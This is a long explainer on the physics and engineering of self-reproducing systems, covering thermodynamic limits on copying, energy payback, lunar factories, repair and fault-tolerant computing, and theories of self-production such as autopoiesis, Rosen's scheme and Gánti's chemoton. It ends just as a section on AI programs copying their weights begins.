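The heat released divided by temperature, plus the internal change in entropy, must be at least the logarithm of the ratio of the growth rate to the decay rate. This minimum is therefore higher for durable things that are copied quickly. It rises slowly, because copying ten times as fast, or making copies that last ten times as long, adds only 2.3 kT. Marsh (2022) points out in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* that the minimum falls to zero when growth only just balances decay.

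The bound restricts the ratio of the growth rate g to the decay rate δ, so a copier that grows and decays ten times as fast has ten times the net growth, g − δ, for the same minimum heat. England concludes that a copier could gain an advantage over similar ones by using parts that wear out sooner.

### RNA, DNA and a bacterium

England's simplest case is an RNA molecule that copies itself in the laboratory by joining two shorter pieces, which makes one new chemical bond. The population doubles in an hour, while the bond's half-life in water is about four years, or about 35,000 times as long. From this ratio, England gives the minimum heat as 7 kilocalories per mole of bonds, though the arithmetic comes closer to 6.5. The reaction releases about 10 kilocalories per mole, which is fairly close to the minimum by either figure.

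DNA is far more durable, with a half-life of 30 million years per bond. The same reaction at the same speed would therefore have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, which is more than the 10 available. On these figures, a DNA molecule copying itself this way could double at most about once every three years. England suggests that this would have favoured RNA over DNA as the first molecule to copy itself.

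Yet cells copy DNA at about 1,000 base pairs a second. England explains that the copying enzyme first clamps onto the strand, which uses energy. While attached, it should also make the reverse reaction much faster, so the half-life of bare DNA in water is the wrong figure to use here. The bound depends heavily on choosing the right reverse process.

The reverse process is much harder to estimate for *E. coli*. England considers a cell in rich broth that divides every 20 minutes and contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that join amino acids into proteins. He supposes that two cells become one again when one falls apart, the other divides slightly early, and one of its daughters falls apart too. He cannot calculate the chance that a cell turns back into food, but it must be smaller than the chance that all its peptide bonds, which normally last about 600 years each, break within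 minutes.

This gives a minimum of about 42 kT per peptide bond. The cell releases 220 kT per bond, a little over five times as much. The decrease in entropy from arranging loose amino acids into proteins accounts for at most about 10 kT per bond. According to England, most of the minimum comes from how fast the cell builds something that does not easily fall apart.

### Falling apart is not building in reverse

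Some of the heat a bacterium gives off may have nothing to do with copying. Saakian and Qian (2016), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III*, point out that an organism releases heat just by staying alive. A fair comparison with the bound would have to separate this heat from the heat released in making a new cell, and England's figure of 220 does not separate them.

They also object that nobody can observe the reverse of a birth. Every step of growth and division would have to run backwards, so two cells merging would not be enough. They argue that the universe is too young and the Earth has too few organisms for anyone to estimate meaningfully how often this happens. They reject death as a substitute because a dead cell has not turned back into its food.

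Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, is less critical of England's estimate. He derives England's general relation by a different route, which also covers quantum systems, and agrees that the exact reverse process is unobservable. But the probability of that process enters the formula only through its logarithm, so even a very crude estimate can be useful. For example, if England's probability were wrong by a factor of 10 to the power of a million, the minimum for *E. coli* would change by 2.3 million kT, out of a total of 67 billion.

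Ruelle's reply deals with imprecision, but Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, disputes England's assumptions about g and δ. England assumes every copier has a fixed chance per hour of making a copy (g) and a fixed chance per hour of falling back into its raw materials (δ). Kolchinsky shows that no copier can have both.

Copying and unaided formation turn the same raw materials into the same product. So if thermodynamics favours copying over its reverse by a factor of a thousand, it favours unaided formation over unaided decay by the same factor. A copier that often decayed into its raw materials unaided would therefore form from them unaided even more often. Most new copies would then have no parent, and the process would not be self-reproduction.

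Copiers can still decay in two other ways. One copier can help take another apart, which exactly reverses copying. This requires two copiers to meet, so each copier's chance of being taken apart rises with the population. Copiers can also break down into waste that differs from their raw materials, as RNA, bacteria and machines usually do. This breakdown is a separate process from copying, and no general law connects its speed to the heat that copying gives off.

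England knew that real copiers decay into waste. He assumed that they decay faster than the copying reaction reverses, which would make his figures safe underestimates. Kolchinsky replies that this assumption can fail even for the RNA molecule. The true reverse of its copying reaction consumes pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying. When pyrophosphate is plentiful, this reaction has removed a nucleotide (one unit of the chain) in as little as a minute in experiments, whereas water takes years to break a bond.

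Even where the assumption holds, the bound may be too weak to matter. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* cells die per generation. With that as the decay rate, copying a bacterium must produce at least 7.6k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, releases more than that minimum. England's own estimate of what the cell produces is 330 billion k.

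Kolchinsky's objection succeeds against the usual reading of the bound as a law relating speed, durability and heat. It does not affect the more general relation in step 2, since Kolchinsky derives that too. Irreversible processes must produce entropy, but nobody can use how often a type of machine breaks down to calculate the least energy needed to copy one.

### What accuracy and selection cost among molecules

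*Information-to-energy trade-offs and the optimal alphabet of polymer replication* (2026) models the copying of chain molecules, which is the job of von Neumann's copier, and compares the information copied with the energy used. With a larger alphabet, each unit of the chain stores more information, but there are more ways to pick the wrong unit during copying.

In the model, the alphabet with the highest ratio of information to energy has about exp(ε) letters, where ε is the energy needed to add one unit, in multiples of kT. Four letters would be best at 1.4 kT. DNA has four letters, but adding a unit takes at least 14 kT, and at that energy the best alphabet would have about a million letters. According to the paper, evolution may not have optimised this ratio at all. The formula also does not account for the difficulty of making a million kinds of chemical unit and telling them apart.

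Selection among molecules also requires energy. Kolchinsky (2021) derived a limit for copiers in a steady state, in work since published as *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2025). If each copying event dissipates free energy σ (energy available to do work, measured here in kT), selection cannot act on fitness differences smaller than exp(−σ). For an RNA copier that dissipates about 5 kT per copy, this limit is about 0.7%.

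When copying releases little free energy, the reverse reaction runs almost as fast, so a slightly better molecule gains very little by being copied more often. At 20 kT, roughly what one ATP molecule provides, the smallest advantage that selection can favor drops to about two parts in a billion. Any machine large enough to see dissipates far more energy than this, so the limit matters for the origin of life but not for robots.

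The minimum also depends on how the copiers reproduce. Piñero and Solé (2018), in *Nonequilibrium entropic bounds for Darwinian replicators*, compare three kinds:

- Simple copiers, which copy themselves alone and grow exponentially.
- Cooperative copiers, which need a second copier to help, so they do badly when they are rare and explosively well when they are common.
- Copiers whose offspring tend to stay stuck to the parent, which slows growth as numbers rise.

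The kind with the lowest minimum changes with crowding. If the rate constant for cooperative copying is four times that for simple copying, the cooperative kind has the lower minimum until active copiers make up a quarter of all the material, and the higher one after that. However, the model assumes that active molecules turn straight back into raw material at a fixed rate, an assumption Kolchinsky rejects.

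### How far machines are above the minimum

Comparing England's bound with the energy used by Cornell's cube-stacking robot is meaningless if we treat breakdown as decay, because a broken robot has not turned back into loose cubes. Kolchinsky's comparison for the death of bacteria is meaningless for the same reason. The robot builds a copy in two and a half minutes. If each copy lasted ten years, the bound would give a minimum of about 15 kT, or 6 × 10^-20 joules. Lifting a half-kilogram cube by ten centimetres takes about half a joule, roughly 10^19 times as much.

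Energy per kilogram is a more useful comparison. On England's figures, *E. coli* releases about 5 million joules of heat for each kilogram of new dry cell. Smelting one kilogram of aluminium takes about 50 million joules of electricity, before any casting, machining or assembly. The comparison favours the bacterium because it starts with ready-made amino acids and sugar, while smelting starts with an oxide. Some of the smelter's energy also stays in the metal. Still, building a machine largely from refined metal probably takes at least ten times as much energy per kilogram as growing a bacterium.

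When a physical machine copies itself, nearly all the energy goes into making the body, and very little into copying the description. The NASA team estimated that the description of its lunar seed would take 272 billion bits. A solid-state drive that writes a gigabyte a second on five watts could copy them in 34 seconds, using 170 joules. This is about 200 billion times the theoretical minimum for erasing that many bits, but it would smelt only about three milligrams of aluminium.

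### An energy budget for a copier

In practice, a machine's growth depends on how much energy it can collect, how much it needs to stay running and how much a copy takes. Let E be the energy needed to build one copy, including the energy used to make its parts. Let P be the power that the parent collects and R the power it spends on running and maintaining itself. Only the difference is available for building, so the time to make a copy is at least:

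E / (P − R)

Suppose a copy takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours and the parent collects one kilowatt. If the parent uses half of that power for its own upkeep, a copy takes at least 2,000 hours, or 83 days. If it uses 90%, a copy takes at least 417 days. As upkeep R approaches collected power P, the time grows without limit, and a machine whose R exceeds its P drains its battery. Saakian and Qian's point about staying alive therefore matters even more for machines than for the theory, because a small rise in upkeep can greatly delay reproduction.

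NASA lost its Opportunity rover when the rover's power supply fell below what it needed to operate. The rover had run on solar panels for more than 14 years on Mars when a dust storm in 2018 blocked the sunlight, and NASA never regained contact.

The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that the parent never waits for parts, loses no energy in storage and does no other work. It also assumes that the parent collects all the energy, but a half-built copy might speed up the process if its solar panels were built first.

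### Energy payback as a ceiling on growth

For a solar panel, R is close to zero, and E/P is its energy payback time, the time a power source must run to return the energy spent on making it. This is about a year for a current silicon panel, less in very sunny places and more in cloudy ones.

If every panel's output went into making more panels, with no delay, capacity would grow at a rate of one over the payback time. With a payback time of one year, it would double in a little over eight months. A solar-powered system cannot grow faster than this, however capable its robots are. It will normally grow much more slowly, because it also needs energy to operate and to build everything else.

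Published payback times are also too short for a system that runs only on its own panels. They usually count a panel's output as the fuel a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity, which contains two or three times as much energy as the electricity itself. A system running only on its panels would burn no fuel, and if it had to supply all its furnace heat from electricity, its payback time could be up to three times as long.

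| Share of output spent on making panels | Doubling time, one-year payback | Doubling time, three-year payback |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 10.4 years |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 20.8 years |

These figures leave out wear. If one panel in thirty fails each year, a system with a one-year payback that uses 10% of its output to make panels would need a third of that for replacements. Its doubling time would rise from about seven years to more than ten. With a three-year payback, the same system would only just replace its failed panels.

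Solar power could support doubling times close to the six months to a year that Moore had in mind, but only if nearly all the energy went into making new panels. A factory that also has to make furnaces, robots and chemical plants needs either panels that take much less energy to make or a different source of power.

### Machines that fetch their own energy

The first well-known robots to recharge themselves were the "tortoises" that the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built in Bristol in the late 1940s. Each had a motor for driving, another for steering, a light sensor, a touch sensor and two vacuum tubes. With a full battery, a tortoise steered towards moderate light and away from bright light. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, so the bright lamp in its charging hutch no longer repelled it. It drove in, touched the contacts and stayed until the battery was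 full and the lamp repelled it again.

The tortoise's falling battery voltage changed its steering directly, without any representation of hunger or of where its hutch was. This was enough to keep it running as long as somebody supplied the hutch with electricity.

Current robots also recharge themselves, with more power. UBTech's Walker S2, a humanoid factory robot introduced in 2025, goes to a rack and swaps its own battery in about three minutes. Figure 03, a humanoid that Figure introduced the same year, charges at two kilowatts through coils in its feet when it steps onto a stand. These robots save people the work of recharging them, but they collect no energy from nature, so in terms of closure they import all of it.

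Robots that get their energy from organic matter come closer to foraging. In the EcoBot project, also in Bristol, Ioannis Ieropoulos and colleagues powered robots with microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria digest food and pass electrons to an electrode. EcoBot-II, from 2004, ran on dead flies. Its fuel cells produced too little power to run it continuously, so it stored charge in capacitors and moved in short bursts. EcoBot-III, from 2010, could also take in food and expel waste.

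A fly contains less than about 100 joules of chemical energy, so eight flies over five days could provide the robot with at most 0.002 watts, even if the bacteria wasted nothing. At that rate, the robot would need about 800 years to collect enough energy to smelt one kilogram of aluminium, even if it used none to move. Digesting flies might power a slow sensor in a remote place, but it could not support a machine that builds metal copies of itself.

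Very small robots can need very little power. In late 2025, researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan reported programmable robots smaller than a grain of salt, which swim, sense temperature and run on light. Their solar cells provide about 75 billionths of a watt. The robots need no charging station, but they depend on chip factories for their bodies, and making chips is the hardest problem in closure.

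None of these machines obtains energy with equipment it made itself. A self-reproducing system has to both make this equipment and use it, since each copy needs its own means of collecting energy before it can reproduce.

### Sunlight or fission for a lunar factory

The Moon has no clouds and almost no air, so a panel that follows the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre whenever the Sun is up. That averages about 680 watts over a month, compared with about 250 for a fixed panel in a very sunny place on Earth. By this measure, if making a panel took no more energy on the Moon than on Earth, the panel could generate that much energy in less than half the time.

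Night lasts about two weeks at most sites on the Moon. Supplying one megawatt through it would take roughly 1,800 tons of batteries, at 200 watt-hours per kilogram. That is 18 times the mass of the NASA team's seed, so the factory would have had to do most of its work by day. A few ridges near the poles have sunlight for most of the year, but they could hold only a limited number of factories.

Ellery proposes in *Technosignatures* that a self-reproducing probe could use lunar resources to build nuclear reactors modelled on Britain's early Magnox power stations. A Magnox reactor can run day and night, and it suits a simple factory because it uses natural uranium and so needs no enrichment plant, which would be very hard to copy. It uses graphite to slow its neutrons and carbon dioxide to carry away heat.

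Fuel is a serious obstacle because even the richer lunar soils contain only a few parts per million of uranium. At two parts per million, and with the 93% recovery that the NASA team assumed for its chemical plant, extracting one kilogram of uranium would take about 540 tons of soil. North Korea's small Magnox-type reactor, which produces about five megawatts of electricity, holds roughly 50 tons of uranium. Fuelling a similar reactor would take about 27 million tons of soil. The NASA factory would process about 4,500 tons a year to copy itself, and at that rate it would need about 6,000 years to process enough soil for the reactor. The reactor would also need hundreds of tons of graphite, and carbon is scarce on the Moon too.

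A concentrated uranium ore would change this calculation, but nobody has found one on the Moon. Thorium is several times more common there than uranium, but it cannot start a chain reaction by itself. A reactor must first convert it into fissile uranium, which requires some fissile fuel to begin with. That fuel could come from Earth as a vitamin part, at least for the first reactors. Ellery suggests looking for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium as traces of past reactors.

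Ellery also mentions a solar alternative that suits a simple factory better. He argues that solar cells dominate in space for historical reasons, not because they are the most efficient choice. A thermionic converter could use mirrors to concentrate sunlight on an electrode until it is hot enough to give off electrons, which a second electrode collects as a current. The converter is closely related to the vacuum tubes that Ellery wants to use in place of chips, so one production line might make both. It would not need pure silicon, but it would still lack sunlight during the two-week lunar night.

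For a first factory, sunlight is the better choice. Working only by day roughly doubles the time between copies, but that is a smaller drawback than having to mine millions of tons of soil for each reactor. Fission becomes more attractive later, when an established industry can mine enough fuel, or wherever a factory must work far from the Sun.

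## Repair, replacement and self-production

A machine with plenty of power still stops when its parts wear out. To last, a system has to replace its parts at least as fast as they fail, and whatever does the repairs also has to be repaired.

### Keeping up with breakdowns

Suppose a factory runs 1,000 machines, and each breaks down once every 100 days on average, which makes ten breakdowns a day. Ten repair robots that each fix one machine a day could just keep pace if they never broke down themselves. If they break down as often as the other machines, eleven robots bring the total to 1,011 machines and about 10.1 breakdowns a day, so eleven are enough, provided they also repair one another. Without those repairs, only about four of the eleven will still work after 100 days, and broken machines will pile up.

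In general, if each machine breaks down b times a day and each repairer fixes r machines a day, repairers must make up at least b/r of the population, which is 1% here. If r is smaller than b, even a population made up entirely of repairers would lose machines faster than it fixed them. A repairer therefore has to fix more than one machine, on average, between its own breakdowns.

Averages do not capture the risk of many robots stopping at once. If an accident stops ten of the eleven robots, the last one can restore the others in about four days by fixing robots before anything else, because the number of working robots can double each day. If the last robot breaks down before it has fixed another, none is left to make repairs and the factory cannot recover on its own.

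Repairs also use up spare parts. If every repair needs one vitamin part and five arrive each day, the factory can keep only about 500 machines running, however many repair robots it has. The supply of imported parts therefore limits the size of even a factory that isn't growing.

### Reliable results from unreliable parts

Signals and stored data can fail, as mechanical parts do. Von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), give the example of a memory that holds one bit by passing a signal round a loop. If the loop makes an error once in a thousand cycles on average, the chance that the bit is right falls to 91% after 100 cycles and 57% after 1,000, and eventually approaches 50%. Gács (1986) later made the general point that information stored anywhere during a computation decays, so something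 must actively maintain it.

Von Neumann's basic remedy was to run three identical units and accept the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose each unit errs with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong in two cases:

- Exactly two units err, with probability 3p²(1 − p).
- All three err, with probability p³.

If three units err independently with probability p, their majority vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. When each unit errs 1% of the time, the majority errs about 0.03% of the time. Voting reduces the error rate only when p is below one half, and increases it when p is higher.

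The calculation assumes a perfect voter. If the voter gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the error rate becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

The output can never be more reliable than the last component that handles it, which here is the voter. If a unit's failure probability p and the voter's failure probability ε are both 1%, the output is wrong 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than that of a single unit with no voter.

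Voting can stop errors from accumulating even when the voters themselves are faulty. A signal that passes through 100 components in a row, each with a 1% chance of flipping it, arrives wrong 43% of the time. If every component instead takes a vote among three independent inputs, the error rate settles at about 1.03%, however long the chain is. This works only if the voters err less than one time in six. Above that limit, the signal eventually becomes no better than chance. For general computations, where components also have to combine different signals, von Neumann could prove the method only for error rates below 0.73%, although he said that a more elaborate version could raise this limit.

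The three inputs to a vote are independent only if each comes from its own copy of everything upstream, so each further step in the computation triples the hardware required. A computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 times as many components, a number von Neumann estimated to be somewhat larger than the number of electrons in the universe.

Von Neumann therefore proposed multiplexing, a scheme that needs fewer components and carries each signal on a bundle of lines instead of one. If at least 93% of the lines are on, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7% are on, it means no. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, a "restoring organ" shuffles and recombines the lines so that a large majority becomes larger. With components that err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions about 3 times in 100 operations, and a bundle of 10,000 lines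 only a few times in ten billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann thought this impractical with the technology of his day but not unreasonable for nerve cells.

Later theorists have kept his division between gates that compute and gates that remove noise. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) treats the two kinds separately, with a threshold for each. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) sets out a proof by William Evans and Leonard Schulman that a component with error rate ε passes on at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information it receives about any input. If components have three inputs each and err more than about 21% of the time, information is lost faster than the circuit's branching can make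 up for, and no circuit, however it is designed, can reliably compute a function of many inputs.

All these results assume that failures are independent, an assumption von Neumann himself called unrealistic. Three computers with the same software bug will all give the same wrong answer. If such a shared fault occurs once in a thousand operations, the majority vote is wrong at least 0.1% of the time, more than three times the 0.03% that the formula gives.

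### Why voting still needs repair

Voting masks a broken unit but doesn't repair it. If one of the three units fails permanently and always gives the wrong answer, the vote is right only when both of the others are right. The error rate then rises from 0.03% to 2%, twice the 1% rate of a single unit.

Without repair, three units that work by majority vote eventually lose their advantage over a single unit. If units last a year on average, the first of the three will fail after about four months and a second about six months later. The trio therefore loses its majority after about ten months, sooner than a single unit would fail. If somebody replaces each failed unit within a day, though, the trio loses its majority only when a second unit fails during that day, which happens about once in 60 years. Repair without spare units would also achieve little, because a single unit would still fail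 about once a year.

The same arithmetic applies to a machine's stored description. The NASA team's lunar seed needed a description of about 272 billion bits. If one bit in a million flips each year, a single copy picks up 272,000 errors a year. A factory that keeps three copies, compares them once a year and corrects any bit that is outvoted would let through about one error a year. With monthly comparisons, it would let through about one every 15 years. Since successors inherit errors in the description, a self-reproducing machine needs this upkeep even if it never repairs its body.

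### Robot Metabolism

Comparing and correcting bits is easy next to removing a dead part from a machine and fitting a new one. Hod Lipson's laboratory at Columbia, which also built the robots that make offspring from loose modules, has demonstrated a simple version. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, a study that *Science Advances* published in July 2025, set two criteria for a process to count as robot metabolism:

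- The robot must grow using only its own abilities. The only active physical help it may have is from other robots built from the same components.
- From outside, the robot may receive only energy and material, and the material must be robots or robot parts. No new type of component may enter.

The Truss Link is a module shaped like a bar, with its own batteries and motors. It weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnetic ball at each end turns freely, so bars can join at almost any angle, and a bar detaches by pulling its magnets inside. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards.

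The robot grew from single bars in five steps:

1. Three of six separate bars joined to form a triangle.
2. The other three formed a three-pointed star.
3. The triangle and the star joined into a flat diamond with a tail.
4. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
5. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

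With the seventh bar, the tetrahedron moved 66.5% faster down a ten-degree slope. Each step covered about a quarter less ground than before but took 16 seconds instead of 36. Growth did not always make the robot faster. The triangle crawled about a quarter as fast as a single bar, though it could steer around obstacles, which a single bar cannot do.

To test replacement, the team had the robot change the Truss Link it used as a walking stick. When a link's battery runs low, its program makes it contract and release its magnets, much as some cells in the body destroy themselves when they are no longer useful. The robot first latched onto a fresh link. The old one then let go and rolled down the slope, and the robot toppled over twice to get into position, lifted the new link and swung it into place. It was walking again about six minutes after the start.

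In other tests, robots crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge, broke apart on landing and reassembled. Several attempts failed, some with bars flying down the ramp. A tetrahedron could also reach down through a slot and lift flat groups of bars to help them become tetrahedra. After the team had settled on a setup, this worked in three of ten attempts.

A person at a keyboard controlled the hardware in all of these experiments, either directly or by starting programmed movements. Folding into a tetrahedron was the hardest step. The team made 37 attempts while it adjusted the course and the operator learned the controls, and the first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. Wyder and colleagues also simulated bars that moved at random, in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of the runs, but the tetrahedron never appeared. The team still concludes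 that the bars could "grow" on their own by acting randomly, given more time. That may be true, but one would also expect no tetrahedra in 2,000 runs if the chance per run were one in a million.

The replacement test was also an easy case. The old bar released itself on command, which a bar with a jammed motor could not do. It was also the walking stick, the only bar the frame does not need. A tetrahedron that lost a bar from its frame would become two triangles hinged along one edge, and might not be able to pick anything up.

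Most importantly, the robot did not make any of its own parts. The second criterion allows this, since finished modules count as material. A cell's metabolism breaks down food and builds new molecules from it, whereas these bars enter the robot whole, each containing more than $200 of materials. The bars have no charging circuit, so someone has to recharge or replace every one the robot discards. For the repair balance, six minutes per replacement is a very good rate, but the robot can sustain it only while people supply fresh bars.

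Lipson is pursuing the idea because he thinks people won't be able to maintain all the robots they come to rely on. "Who is going to take care of these robots?" he asks in Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*. Replacing modules is plausibly part of the answer, because a robot built from a few standard parts needs only a few kinds of spare.

### Carrying on with the damage

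A robot with no spare parts can sometimes learn to work without the part it has lost. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body from how it moved, noticed when part of a leg was missing and found a new way to walk. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) described a robot that adapted without diagnosing the damage. Before going into service, it built a large library of gaits in simulation. After an injury, it tried a few promising gaits from the library and found one that worked in less than two minutes.

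Newer controllers adapt faster. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single controller in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots, none of which had three legs, then ran it on real robots it had never controlled. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight onto the other three legs, and was walking again within two or three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds, then moved forwards by swinging its thighs further. The controller adjusts its commands using its memory of the preceding seconds, including any falls, without retraining.

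Other systems update their model of their own body when the body changes. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) had a robot arm learn its own shape and movements from ordinary camera video of itself. After they replaced one of its links with a bent one, the arm's predictions no longer matched the video, and it used new images to correct its model.

*Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes legged robots with no central body. Each module has its own motor, battery and computer, so even a severed leg can roll away by itself. Howard (2026), in *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you*, reports that these robots can "figure out new ways of moving" after losing limbs, but Yu's team had trained the controller beforehand on a range of amputations. The controller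 also coped with some that were not in its training. People bolt the modules together, and Yu and colleagues say the robots cannot yet take in new modules or repair themselves.

A damaged robot can regain some movement more easily than a good gait. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, points out that a gait can look good in a trial of less than a second and then deteriorate. Kim's method predicts how each gait will hold up over repeated use, without returning the robot to a starting position between trials. In 108 tests on a simulated six-legged robot, it raised the quality of the final gait by 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1 and cut the share of very poor outcomes by 28 percentage points, compared with a method similar to the one from 2014. Scores still remained low after the loss of all or part of a leg.

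Adapting to damage delays a robot's failure but doesn't change the balance between damage and repair. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) reports a real six-legged robot that could walk again with two legs missing. Suppose each leg of such a robot lasts a year on average. A robot that needs all six legs will stop after about two months, while one that can walk on any four will keep going for a little over seven months before it needs a new leg.

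### Autopoiesis

Some theorists of life hold that self-maintenance is more basic than reproduction. A mule cannot reproduce, but it is clearly alive, and its body constantly rebuilds itself. A system must also hold together long enough to reproduce. However, viruses and von Neumann's robot can reproduce without being able to maintain themselves.

The best-known theory of self-production is autopoiesis, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the early 1970s. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes produces components, some of which form a boundary that holds the components close enough together for the network to keep producing them. A cell's metabolism, for instance, makes the membrane that stops the molecules it depends on from leaking away.

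In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated a minimal example on a grid. A catalyst turns pairs of loose particles into links, and the links join into a closed chain around the catalyst. Loose particles can pass through the chain, but links and the catalyst cannot. Occasionally a link in the chain decays, and a spare link from inside drifts into the gap and closes it. When McMullin and Varela rebuilt the simulation in 1997, they found that the published description had left out a rule. Without that rule, the spare links bonded to one another, so they were not free to repair the chain.

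A machine is self-producing if it produces the parts and the boundary that make it up. A car factory fails this test because it produces cars, and the Truss Link robot fails because it collects its parts without producing any. A lunar factory with complete closure would produce its own parts, since it would make and replace all its machines. It is less clear that it would produce its own boundary. It would make its floor and roof, but these do not hold its production together as a membrane holds a cell together.

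That uncertainty is one objection to autopoiesis, which fits cells well but gives little guidance about what counts as a boundary elsewhere. A more serious objection is that the theory leaves out inheritance. The simulated chain can repair itself, but it has no description to pass on, so the theory does not explain how such a system could produce anything more complex. Maturana and Varela regarded reproduction and evolution as secondary, which is reasonable when defining an individual organism but makes the theory incomplete as an account of life as a whole.

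### Rosen's closed loop of causes

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen asked what produces the parts of a system that produce other parts. In 1958 he began publishing on what he called (M,R)-systems, for metabolism and repair. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) traces the idea to the fact that a cell's metabolism produces the catalysts it depends on.

*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) sets out the scheme in three equations:

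- B = f(A). Metabolism, f, turns raw material A into products B.
- f = Φ(B). Repair, Φ, uses the products to make new metabolism.
- Φ = β(f). Replication, β, uses metabolism to make new repair.

Rosen's terms are misleading, because "repair" means making replacements and "replication" means renewing the repair function, not producing offspring. The scheme seems to need a further component to make β, another to make that component, and so on. Rosen stopped this regress by letting the products B serve as β, so no further component is needed.

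Rosen borrowed the term "efficient cause" from Aristotle, for whom the efficient cause of a house is its builder. He called organisms "closed to efficient causation", meaning that they take in material from outside, but everything in them that makes something is made inside. A machine passes this test if it makes everything in it that makes or replaces something. Present-day robots clearly fail the test, which is very close to Ellery's test of closure.

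Rosen went further and claimed that a computable model could capture parts of an organism but never its whole organisation. In *Life Itself* (1991), he argued that in any machine the chain of makers eventually leads outside the machine, and that a closed loop of makers therefore cannot be completely simulated on a computer.

The equations do not support this. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* reports that Matteo Mossio and colleagues solved them in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which functions can take other functions, or themselves, as input. The lambda calculus can express only what a computer can compute. A trivial solution even fits into two lines of Python:

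```
def g(x):
    return g
```

This function returns itself whatever its input. If f, Φ and B are all g, then g(A) = g, g(B) = g and g(f) = g, so all three equations hold. The example shows that a computer can implement a closed loop of functions, though g is not an organism and the example leaves out Rosen's further requirement that the loop be able to close in only one way.

Critics have also disputed other steps in Rosen's argument. *Integral Biomathics* reports an analysis that found his central proof wrong, partly because the machines it rules out do not realistically represent what artificial life can be. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) accepts that systems can exist in which every component gets its replacement from other components. Rosen thought the existence of β followed from the rest of the scheme, but the paper argues that it does not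 and is better treated as an assumption about living things.

The scheme is also very abstract. It has no membrane, and Rosen never worked through an example with actual chemical reactions. *Closing the Loop* (2024) quotes the remark that (M,R)-systems are general enough to cover all kinds of mathematical structures, including computational models. If so, the scheme cannot do what Rosen wanted, which was to separate organisms from computations.

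Even if Rosen's claim about models were true, it would not show that a self-maintaining machine is impossible. A factory whose machines make one another is a physical object, and it would work whether or not anyone could simulate it completely. Rosen's question about what makes the machines that make other machines is still a good test without his argument about computability.

### Gánti's chemoton

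The Hungarian chemical engineer Tibor Gánti proposed a more concrete design in the 1970s. His chemoton is an imaginary minimal cell with three coupled chemical systems:

- A cycle of reactions takes in nutrients, gives off waste and doubles its own ingredients each time round. It also produces the units of a chain molecule and an unfinished form of a membrane molecule.
- The chain molecule, or template, copies itself from those units. Each unit that joins the new chain releases a by-product.
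- The by-product reacts with the unfinished membrane molecules and completes them, and they then join the membrane around the whole system.

The membrane can therefore grow only as fast as the template copies itself, and the template can copy itself only as fast as the cycle supplies units. No part can outgrow the others, even without a separate control mechanism. When the membrane has roughly doubled, it becomes unstable and splits in two.

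Gánti separated what a thing needs to be alive from what life needs to continue. He held that a living thing must have a metabolism, stability, a distinct identity and a subsystem that carries information. Growth, reproduction and the capacity to evolve are needed only for life to continue, so a mule counts as alive even though it is sterile. The chemoton, however, cannot easily maintain itself without reproducing. Its cycle keeps doubling its ingredients, so with enough nutrients the chemoton grows and divides instead of staying as it is.

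To pass this test, a machine needs a working metabolism, an enclosure and a stored description, and the three must stay coordinated. Von Neumann's design has a stored description and a controller that keeps copying and building in order, but it has no metabolism. The Truss Link robot has none of the three in Gánti's sense. A lunar factory could have a metabolism and a description, with a computer to match the output of each process to the needs of the others. The factory would also have to maintain that computer, whereas the chemoton's chemistry coordinates its processes without a separate controller.

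The main objection to the chemoton is that its template carries much less usable information than DNA or von Neumann's tape. In the basic model, the length of the chain and the supply of units affect how fast the system grows, but the order of the units has no effect. Later versions give the template more functions, such as catalysis. Chemists have also made separate parts of the design, such as templates that copy themselves and membranes that grow and divide, but synchronizing all three systems inside one droplet is much harder.

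## AI programs that copy themselves or build their successors

An AI program only has to copy files to reproduce itself, whereas a factory has to make furnaces, motors and chips. A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, consists of billions of numbers called weights, which a computer can copy as easily as any other large file. The copy does nothing until it has a computer to run on, and the program cannot make one.

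### What a copy consists of

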